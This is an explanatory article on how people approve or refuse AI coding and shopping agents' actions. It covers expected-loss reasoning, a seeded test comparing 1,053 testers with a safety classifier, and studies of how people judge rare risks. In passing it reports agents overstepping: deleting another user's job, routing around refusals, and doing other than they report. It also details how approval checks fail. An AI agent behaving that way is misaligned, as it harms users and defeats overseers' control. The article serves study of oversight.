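# How human approvers weigh rare but severe failures when signing off on AI agent actions

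## What an approver decides, and what a rare disaster costs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by running commands on a computer, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking some of these actions. The person who allows or refuses the action is the approver, and the message that shows the action and asks for an answer is the approval prompt. Companies add this step because agents make mistakes and sometimes overreach, meaning they go beyond what the user asked for or authorised.

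Almost every request that reaches an approver is harmless, but a very few would wipe a database, leak a password or send money to the wrong place. The approver has to keep looking for these dangerous requests, even though they may never have seen one and the usual requests give them little reason to look. Baggage screeners, radiologists, nurses and people browsing the web face versions of the same task, and researchers were studying it in those settings long before AI agents existed.

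### Two approval prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A programmer describes a task, and the agent writes code and runs commands on the programmer's machine. In manual mode, it asks before changing files or running commands, except for a fixed set of read-only commands. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample prompt in which the agent asks to run a project's automated tests.

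| On the screen | What it means |
|---|---|
| "Run the test suite" | A short description of the action, which the agent writes |
| `npm test` | The command itself |
| "Do you want to proceed?" | The question to the approver |
| "Yes" | Run this command once |
| "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" | Run it, and save a rule that lets later commands beginning with `npm test` run without a prompt in this project |
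| "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Run it, and let an automatic classifier review later actions in the person's place |
| "No" | Refuse |

The approver sees the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under the name "test". Test scripts often empty a database and refill it with sample records, and a setting in another file determines which database they use. If that setting points to the company's live customer records, running such a script destroys them, but the approval prompt looks the same as it does for a harmless run.

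Agents also make mistakes because of this gap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases where an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test resource, or assumes that someone else's branch (a separate line of work on the code) is its own. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster and tried to delete it. A deletion command like that contains the job's name or number, but neither shows whose job it is.

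Programmers who approve agent actions know that they are partly guessing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had approved an action and watched the agent do something different from what they expected. Another could not tell at all what sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts, were doing. In the survey, 62.6% doubted whether agents were taking the actions they reported. The participants were volunteers describing their own work, so the percentage is a rough guide.

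With a consumer agent, the approver may instead be deciding whether to buy something. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay for things. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). The payment network issues a substitute card number only after this approval, so neither the agent nor the shop handles the real one (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

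The buyer also can't tell from the items, the total and the card whether the seller will deliver, or whether the agent understood what they wanted the item for. The fingerprint establishes who approved the purchase, which is useful in a dispute, but a person can give a fingerprint without reading the prompt. The total does show the buyer roughly the most that this purchase can cost them, whereas the coding prompt gives no figure for the damage that `npm test` could do. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also promises that the card's existing protections for eligible disputes still apply.

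Some approvals also cover future requests that nobody has seen yet. When a programmer picks "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code normally applies the saved rule to future sessions anywhere in that project. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period.

### Base rate, severity and the two ways to be wrong

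The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all requests that are dangerous. Severity is the size of the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead. It is easiest to work with as an amount of money, although a leaked medical record or a lost customer has no set price.

The severity of a failure depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action and how hard that would be. The same command can delete a file that takes a few minutes to restore from a backup, or permanently destroy the only copy. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how. Some of the people they interviewed already reason this way. One relies on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of code, to make mistakes recoverable.

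Companies use reversibility to decide when to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists being "difficult to undo" among the reasons an action may need additional review, along with affecting another service and exposing sensitive information. A text message, for example, cannot easily be taken back, even though the approver can see nearly everything that matters before it is sent. According to OpenAI's release notes (2026), ChatGPT by default asks the user to approve both the message and the recipients before sending anything through Apple Messages. For some actions, designers give the approver no choice. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent that operates a web browser, bars permanent deletions and purchases whatever the user has permitted.

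An approver can make two kinds of error. One is a miss, which means allowing a dangerous request, and the miss rate is the share of *dangerous* requests that the approver allows. The other is a false alarm, which means refusing a harmless request, and the false-alarm rate is the share of *harmless* requests that the approver refuses. When dangerous requests are rare, overall accuracy is almost useless for judging an approver. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, an approver who says yes to everything is right 99.98% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. A high approval rate is also almost useless on its own. By Anthropic's count, users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, but careful people would accept most of them too.

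### The expected-loss rule

The expected loss from a request is the probability that it does harm, *p*, times the loss if it does, *L*. Refusing has a cost as well, *C*: the delay, and perhaps the value of the work that now does not get done. An approver who wants to keep average losses down should refuse when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *L* gives *p* > *C*/*L*. The fraction *C*/*L* is the decision threshold, the probability of disaster above which a refusal is justified. When the possible loss is enormous and a refusal does little harm, the threshold is tiny, and the approver should refuse even requests that are very probably fine.

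*C* depends partly on the software. In Claude Code, a programmer can attach a reason to a "No". The agent then receives the reason and keeps working, so the refusal may cause only a short detour. A "No" without a reason, on a prompt from the main conversation, stops the agent's turn. The rule also relies on refusals preventing the harm, so it overstates the value of a refusal that the agent can work around. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

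Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate of how dangerous real agents are, that one request in 5,000 would destroy data worth $200,000 and the rest are harmless. The expected loss per request is $200,000 ÷ 5,000, or $40. If reading a request properly takes 30 seconds and the approver's time is worth $120 an hour, each reading costs $1. If reading catches half the dangerous requests, it saves an average of $20 for each $1 spent.

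If the data is worth $500 instead, the expected loss drops to 10 cents a request. Reading the request costs $1 and saves only 5 cents of that loss, so an approver who clicks through these prompts without looking is behaving sensibly.

| Loss if the request is dangerous | Expected loss per request | Saved by reading | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $40 | $20 | $1 |
| $10,000 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
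| $500 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $1 |

Reading the requests breaks even if a disaster would cost $10,000. If it would cost $200,000, reading pays for itself even if it catches only one dangerous request in 40. Reading all 5,000 requests takes about 42 hours and is certain to cost $5,000, whereas the average saving of $100,000 depends on a single request that may never appear.

Reading a request is useful because it changes the approver's estimate of *p*. Suppose that refusing a harmless request costs $100 of lost work, so the threshold is $100 ÷ $200,000, or one in 2,000. An unread request has a one in 5,000 chance of being dangerous, which is below the threshold, so an approver who couldn't read it should approve it. Now suppose that a warning sign, such as the name of a live server in the command, appears in half of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 500,000 requests, 100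 are dangerous. The sign appears in 50 of those and in about 5,000 harmless ones, so a request with the sign has roughly a 1% chance of being dangerous. The approver should refuse it, because the expected loss from approving it is nearly $2,000, compared with $100 for refusing.

About 99 in 100 of these refusals will also be wrong. The false alarms are still worth accepting, because they cost only about $1 per request when averaged over all requests. After that and the cost of reading, $18 of the $20 is left. But the approver and the colleagues waiting for the work will see a long run of refusals that seem pointless.

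Saved permissions raise the expected loss from a single approval. If a "don't ask again" rule lets through 1,000 later requests of average danger, the click that created the rule carries an expected loss of $40,000.

The rule is risk-neutral, so it treats one loss of $200,000 as being as bad as 5,000 losses of $40. A small firm that would not survive losing its customer records should include the value of the firm in *L*, not just the cost of the data.

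### Three errors behind the same click

The $20 that reading saves is the share of dangers it catches (one half) times the probability of danger (one in 5,000) times the loss ($200,000). An approver can misjudge any of these three numbers.

*Not noticing the danger* affects the share caught. The approver skips the prompt, or looks at it without taking in the server's name. They may already know that a wiped database is a real and terrible possibility, so explaining the risk to them again won't help. It helps to display the database's name prominently, remove clutter around it, and show fewer of the trivial prompts that wear down their attention. When the decisive fact isn't on the screen, as with `npm test`, even a careful approver will miss it, so the prompt has to be fixed first.

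*Misjudging how likely it is* changes the probability in the approver's estimate. This approver reads the command, sees that it could wipe a database, and thinks that such things never happen. If they put the odds at one in a million, the expected loss looks like 20 cents and reading seems to save 10 cents. Skipping the reading is reasonable given that belief, but the belief is wrong by a factor of 200. It is an easy mistake to make, because someone who answers 50 requests a day needs 100 working days to get through 5,000, and even then has a 37% chance of having met no dangerous request. A brighter warning does little for this person, who has already seen the danger and dismissed it. They need figures from many users' records on how often such requests occur, since their own experience is too short to show it.

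*Giving severity too little weight* means treating the loss as smaller than it is. The approver has noticed the danger and has the odds about right, but acts as though only $500 were at stake. Perhaps they assume that a backup exists, or perhaps the data belongs to a customer, so somebody other than the person spending the 30 seconds would bear the loss. More accurate odds will not correct this, but a statement of what would be lost and whether anyone could recover it might. Salerno and colleagues suggest stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. An organisation can also give the decision to whoever would bear the loss, or reduce the loss itself with tested backups or a spending limit.

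An approver who makes any of the three errors clicks "Yes", and so does one who soundly approves an action with only $500 at stake. An investigator can't tell these cases apart from a log of answers alone. The investigator also has to learn what the approver saw, and how likely and how costly the approver thought a failure would be.

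## The test of 1,053 people shown one dangerous command

Ordinary logs can't show how often people approve dangerous requests, because nobody has marked which requests were dangerous. In a seeded test, the experimenter places a known dangerous request among ordinary ones and records who approves it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a seeded test of 1,053 people, most of whom approved the dangerous command.

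The company used the experiment to defend its decision to start new sessions in auto mode, where a classifier replaces the approver. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

### What the testers did

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code or real projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour counted. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

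Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With this many people, the sampling error on the human figure is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also published how many commands only the people stopped and how many only the classifier stopped, so readers can work out by subtraction how many both stopped and how many neither did.

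| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, people added little as a second check behind the classifier. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those. If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, people would have refused about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder than usual for people too. Asking both about every command would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. These testers had to answer every prompt, though, and someone who sees only a few hard cases may read them more closely.

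The experiment measured misses but not false alarms, which matter because an approver who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. There is no such figure for the testers, but Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about that rate, they were only four or five times as likely to refuse a command that could do serious damage as a harmless one. This is a rough comparison between two groups of people, but it suggests that the testers' refusals were only loosely related to danger.

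### Fewer refusals later in the session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* claims more generally that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each one.

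But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who reach 50 prompts may differ from those who don't. Perhaps they click faster, or they refuse almost nothing and so keep the agent moving.

The published refusal rate could have fallen from 17% early in the session to 5% by the fiftieth prompt without any tester getting tired. For example, half the testers might be careful and refuse 29% of dangerous commands throughout a session, while the other half are hasty and refuse 5% throughout. The average early on would be 17%. If the careful testers work slowly and all finish before their fiftieth prompt, only the hasty ones are left and the average drops to 5%.

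The 5% refusal rate among testers who saw the command after 50 prompts is based on few refusals. If testers who saw it mid-session refused at a rate between 5% and 17%, the late group had at most about 300 people, and so at most about 15 refusals. A larger late group would have pulled the overall refusal rate below 13.6%.

Anthropic could separate the two explanations by placing the dangerous prompt at a random position and then comparing early and late positions only among testers who completed, say, 60 prompts. It has not published such a comparison. Wauters (2026) comes closer in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game where players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters grouped the plays by how many commands the player completed and tracked the miss rate over the course of play in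 each group, which keeps the kind of player roughly constant. In every group, misses became rarer over the first few commands and more common again towards the end. So players did get worse during a play, although Wauters points out that they may have been rushing to score a few more commands in the last seconds.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Usage records are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users run about 20% of their sessions on full automatic approval, and Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones. People who distrust the agent may stop using it before they become experienced. Experienced users also interrupt the agent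 more often while it works, so some of them have shifted their attention from approving actions to monitoring the work.

Fatigue very probably explains some of the 12-point fall, but nobody can yet say how much. A third explanation is that testers may have learned to expect harmless prompts, since fifty in a row are some evidence that the next one will be harmless too. That could happen even if every tester stayed alert and none dropped out.

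### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. But they reject 39% of plans, in which the agent outlines what it intends to do.

The 97% approval rate is not evidence that many users click by reflex, as Anthropic takes it to be, though they may well do so. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, a perfect approver would approve 99.98%, which is more than real users approve. Real users refuse about 150 requests in every 5,000. At most one of those is dangerous, so they must refuse the rest for other reasons. Users who refuse 3% of harmless requests would have an approval rate of 96.98% if they caught every dangerous request and 97.00% if they missed every one. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because agents may have started proposing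 better commands.

The rejected plans at least show that these users don't agree to everything, but the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention. A plan can be wrong in many ordinary ways, and users ask for a different one by rejecting it, while a single command to list some files gives them little to object to.

Other records also show users actively supervising agents. In the real Claude Code sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (2026), users corrected the agent after about 46% of their instructions. The rate was similar in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers evidently watch whether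 the agent is doing what they want, so a command that wipes a database may not prompt them to step in if the agent still seems on course for a correct result.

Many commands never trigger an approval prompt. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. It found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes or uploads files, so Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as nearly equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

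62% of users had at some time switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Some of those sessions may have run in an isolated environment where the agent could damage nothing valuable, so they weren't all necessarily reckless. But the experiment covers only prompts that someone has to answer, so a manager can learn only a limited amount about a whole team from the 13.6%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and 80 of those involved automatic approval.

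### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The experiment used a mock-up, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all of them came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

The severity scale ran from 0 for a fully reversible local action, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Damage to live systems, such as deleting rows from a production database, scored 7. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other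 severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of *flagged* sessions, and they could differ even if the two modes were equally dangerous. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3%. If auto mode triggers them more easily and they flag 2,625 of its sessions, the harmful share is 2.4%. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing how many sessions of each kind it started with and how many its systems flagged.

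Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who follows that advice will do their most dangerous work under manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Session length may have the opposite effect. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, which gives it more chances to do harm in each session, so the 2.4% figure may understate how well the classifier works.

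A session in manual mode can also contain commands that nobody approved at the time, because a saved rule let them through. The published figures don't separate any harm caused by these commands from harm that a person approved. The severity grades come from a model, with no published check against human graders.

The comparison is still useful, because it involves real code and real losses, and it favours the classifier, as the experiment does. But it is not good evidence that a particular user who switches to auto mode will more than halve their risk.

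### Why so many testers said yes

Anthropic commissioned this study of a product it sells. It did not publish a list of the dangerous commands, so readers have only its description of them as "clearly dangerous". A classifier will do well on commands like those its makers had in mind when they built it. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach from inside the company, as Anthropic acknowledged at the time.

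In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main finding and agreed that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour. He noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the company's claim to have largely defeated prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

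The experiment compared auto mode with the average tester and did not measure careful approvers separately. It therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's earlier statement that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. But it makes the company's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand look optimistic, unless the reviewer is far more careful than the typical tester.

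A bigger problem is that the testers had little reason to refuse. In the expected-loss rule, the loss *L* from wiping a test environment is close to zero for the tester, while a refusal might hold up the task they are being paid to finish. A tester could have understood the command perfectly and approved it for that reason. Of the people who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

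Higher stakes may also increase scrutiny less than one would hope. Wu and colleagues found that the 65 developers in their survey who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, were more likely than the others to approve actions without close review, for six of the seven types of action. These developers chose to take part and reported their own habits, and a failure would usually harm someone else. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that the testers would have caught most of the commands if the code had been real.

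The result also depends on who the testers were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduced. A person who can't read shell commands has little chance of spotting a dangerous one. Anthropic argues that the typical Claude Code user is a developer with the expertise to judge these requests. If many of the testers lacked that expertise, their 13.6% understates how often real users would catch a dangerous command.

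In the game that Wauters analysed, players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of theirs. The players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands, and they lost points for letting one through. Anthropic's testers had just one target in a whole session, and people find rare targets harder to spot than common ones (the prevalence effect). The players also blocked many harmless commands, including a routine one for clearing out old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. Their low miss rate therefore came partly from suspicion, not just skill. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

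The experiment doesn't show whether the 910 testers who approved the command had noticed that it was dangerous. Some may not have read it. Others may have read it but assumed that an agent in a professional study would never propose something harmful. Others may have recognised the danger but decided that it didn't matter in a test environment. These would be errors of not noticing, misjudging the probability and underweighting the severity, respectively, though the third may not be an error in a test environment.

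Surveys somewhat support the idea that people don't look. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

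Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in the code, less often approved some of the most dangerous types of action without close review. But among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from 67% of the others. Checking the agent's code and checking its commands seem to be separate habits.

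The game gives more direct evidence of the same problem. Players approved its most-missed command, `npm run analyze`, 64.7% of the time. The command starts a script with a harmless-sounding name, but the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, included the script's contents, which showed that it would send data to an outside server. Wauters suspects that players didn't read the history closely. Some may have read it and not understood it.

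A repeat of Anthropic's experiment could test whether people approved the dangerous command because they didn't take it in or because nothing was at stake. Anthropic could record how long each prompt stayed on the screen, and stop some testers straight after the dangerous one to ask what they had just approved and what it would have done. It could also offer half the testers a bonus that they would lose if the test environment was damaged. Testers who can't name the command did not take it in, and a better display might help them. If testers can describe the damage exactly, and the bonus makes them refuse, then much of the 86.4% comes from working in an environment where they had nothing to lose.

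## Experiments on odds learned from experience and odds read in a description

An approver who answers fifty harmless prompts in a row learns something about the odds of a harmful one without being told them. Psychologists and economists have compared learning odds from experience with reading them, usually by having people choose between gambles for small sums of money. People who read the odds of a rare loss tend to avoid the gamble, whereas people who learn the same odds by trial more often take it. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap.

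### The two tasks

In a description task, the experimenter tells participants every possible outcome and its probability before they choose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), for example, gave people a hypothetical choice between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, but only 20% of people took the gamble, as Erev recounts in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (2024). Most people chose as if the large loss were more likely than 1 in 1,000, which psychologists call overweighting.

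In an experience task, participants see two unmarked buttons and aren't told the odds. Each press produces a random outcome from the gamble behind that button. In the sampling version, participants press as often as they like without winning or losing anything, then make one choice that counts. In the feedback version, every press counts, and participants see what they won or lost each time. Some experimenters also show what the other button would have paid. Approving an agent's requests is more like the feedback version, because every decision has real consequences.

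Greg Barron and Ido Erev (2003) gave participants the feedback version of a choice between a certain gain of 3 and an 80% chance of 4, where the rare event is winning nothing. Participants chose the gamble 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice in words, only 20% of people took the gamble. Barron and Erev also offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Participants chose this gamble 60% of the time, averaged over 48 people and 400 rounds, according to Blavatskyy's (2003) *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*. The gamble was far riskier than the certain loss, and its average loss of 3.2 was slightly larger.

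Barron and Erev's participants had learned from experience and had chosen hundreds of times, and either could explain why their results differed from Kahneman and Tversky's. To find out which mattered, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues used the sampling version, in which people choose only once (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, 2004). They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read the odds and half learned them by pressing buttons, and each student faced three of six choices. Each point was worth 2 cents.

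| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
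| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |

In all six choices, the rare outcome had less influence on people who had sampled than on people who had read the odds, though with only 25 people in each group, the difference for the 20% chance of winning 4 could be due to chance. The choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 is the closest to an approval. The certain loss corresponds to the burden of reading or refusing a request, and the loss of 32 to the disaster. Twice as many people took that risk after sampling as after reading the odds.

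Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people who learn from experience underweight rare events, meaning that they choose as if those events were less likely than they are. Hertwig and Erev report in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (2009) that when experimenters asked participants how often they had seen the rare outcome, the answers were about right or slightly too high. A person can therefore remember correctly how often something happened and still choose as if it happened less often.

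### The size of the gap

Later experiments found a smaller average gap than the 36 percentage points in this one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) covers 80 data sets that used the sampling version, with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on the usual measure and 13.4 on another.

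The average combines types of choice with very different gaps. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain amount, but it almost disappeared on the usual measure when they chose between two gambles. Approvals are closer to the first type, since an approver accepts a small and fairly predictable loss to avoid an unlikely disaster. In choices of this type, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. However, researchers in this field count any probability of 20% or less as rare, so applying their results to odds of one request in 5,000 is a long extrapolation.

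### What 1,000 approvals can teach

The largest cause of the gap is that people see too few outcomes. Participants in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues pressed the buttons a median of 15 times before choosing, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. All 12 people who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected took that gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. In 36% of trials across the studies in the meta-analysis, people chose without ever seeing one of the possible outcomes.

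If a rare event has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *k* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Erev points out that this chance is above one half when *k* is less than log(0.5)/log(1 − *p*). If the event has a 1 in 20 chance, most people who see 13 or fewer outcomes never see it. For a danger that occurs in one request in 5,000, the limit is 3,465 requests, which an approver who answers 50 a day takes about 70 working days to reach.

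After 1,000 approvals, which take 20 working days at that rate, the chance of having met no danger is (4,999/5,000)^1,000, or 82%.

| Dangerous requests met in 1,000 | Share of approvers | Danger rate in their own experience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | Zero |
| One | 16% | 1 in 1,000, five times the true rate |
| Two or more | 2% | At least 1 in 500, ten times the true rate |

No single approver's experience can match the true rate, because that rate implies an average of one fifth of a dangerous request per approver, and each approver meets a whole number of them. The combined records of a thousand such approvers are still accurate, because they will include about 200 dangerous requests in a million.

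A thousand safe approvals are also very weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose an approver starts out thinking it equally likely that the agent never proposes anything dangerous and that it does so once in 5,000 requests. A thousand safe approvals in a row are certain if the agent is harmless and 82% likely if it is not, so the approver should lower the probability that the agent is dangerous from 50% to 45%. An approver who is then sure that nothing will go wrong has misjudged the odds, even if they read every prompt carefully.

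Approvers learn even less from real approvals than participants learn from pressing buttons in an experiment. In the laboratory the loss appears on the screen at once, whereas a leaked password may do its damage weeks later, and to somebody else, so the approver counts that request as safe. After a refusal, the approver usually never finds out what the command would have done. Hertwig and Erev describe how such missing information can make people too cautious, like a cat that jumps on a hot stove, then avoids all stoves and never learns that most are cold. In feedback experiments, people choose the safe option more often if they can't see what the risky one would have paid. An approver who has approved one harmful deletion may refuse every deletion from then on, and never learn how many would have been harmless.

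### Recent outcomes and recalled ones

Recency is the tendency to give recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so recency would reduce its influence even on someone who has seen many. Hertwig and colleagues split each participant's draws into an early and a late half. The late half predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the early half.

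Of the 21 later studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found recency, nine found no effect of order, and two found that early outcomes counted for more. When they reanalysed the data, recency appeared only where participants decided for themselves when to stop sampling. One explanation is that people stop once their latest draws seem to favour one button. Those draws will then agree with the final choice even if the person gave every draw equal weight. Approvers can't stop the prompts whenever they feel ready to decide, so this evidence has little bearing on them.

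The feedback version is a better comparison, and in it the effect of a rare outcome changes over later rounds. Erev reports that participants were least likely to respond to the outcome three rounds later, for example by avoiding the risky button after a large loss, and most likely to respond 11 to 16 rounds later. Erev suggests that people rely on past situations that resemble the current one. Right after a large loss, they have few such rounds to draw on, and most of those probably turned out well. If approvers behave the same way, they may not be at their most careful right after an accident.

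People can also rely on only a few remembered outcomes even when they have seen many. Hertwig and Erev report that in a contest to predict people's choices, all the leading models of choice from experience assumed that a person recalls only about five past outcomes for each option. If an approver has seen one dangerous request in 1,000 and recalls five requests at random, the dangerous one will be among them only 0.5% of the time. But people don't recall events at random, and an approver who has lost a database will probably remember it. Hertwig and Erev acknowledge that rare events, when they happen, often affect people more than their odds justify.

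### Sampling error or weighting

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap would remain if people had accurate information. In 2006 Fox and Hadar reanalysed the data from the 2004 experiment, replacing the true odds of each gamble with the frequencies participants had seen. The choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard account of decisions from description, in which people *over*weight rare outcomes. On this view, many participants ignored the rare loss simply because they had never seen it.

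Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, designed an experiment to separate four possible causes of the gap. They randomly assigned 198 people to five groups and presented each gamble as a deck of cards in two colours. One group read the percentages. A second group turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and could see a record of the cards while they chose. This group had the same information as the first, in a different format.

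One of the other three groups had no on-screen record, which tested the effect of memory. The second group had the record, but the experimenters did not tell them they had seen the whole deck. This tested the effect of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves. The third group was also unsure of the odds and saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true proportions, which introduced sampling error.

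Choices consistent with overweighting were 9.35 percentage points less common among people who had sampled than among people who had read the odds, almost exactly the average in the meta-analysis. Of the four causes, only sampling error had a statistically significant effect by itself, and only when the rare colour had come up less often than its odds implied. The effects of format, memory and ambiguity were all in the expected direction but not significant, and an experiment with about 40 people in each group could easily miss small effects. There were some signs of a gap without sampling error when people had to rely on memory and the rare outcome was a prize.

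The meta-analysis gives more support to the view that sampling error explains only part of the gap. In studies that reduced or removed sampling error, for example by making people take 100 draws, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, although individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. The gap also persisted in 3,681 trials that Wulff and colleagues picked out because participants happened to see nearly the true frequencies. *Beware of black swans* (2014), a joint review by de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, including Erev and Hertwig as well as Fox, also concludes that a gap remains without sampling error. Hertwig and Erev add that in the feedback version, rare events have too little influence even after a hundred rounds in which people see every outcome.

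Researchers disagree partly because they ask two different questions. One is whether people who learn from experience give rare events less weight than people who read the odds, and the meta-analysis suggests that they do. The other is whether those who learn from experience give rare events less weight than the frequencies they saw would justify. Cubitt and colleagues found that, without sampling error, both groups overweighted rare outcomes, though those who had learned from experience did so somewhat less. Other studies that estimated these weights are split almost evenly between underweighting and overweighting.

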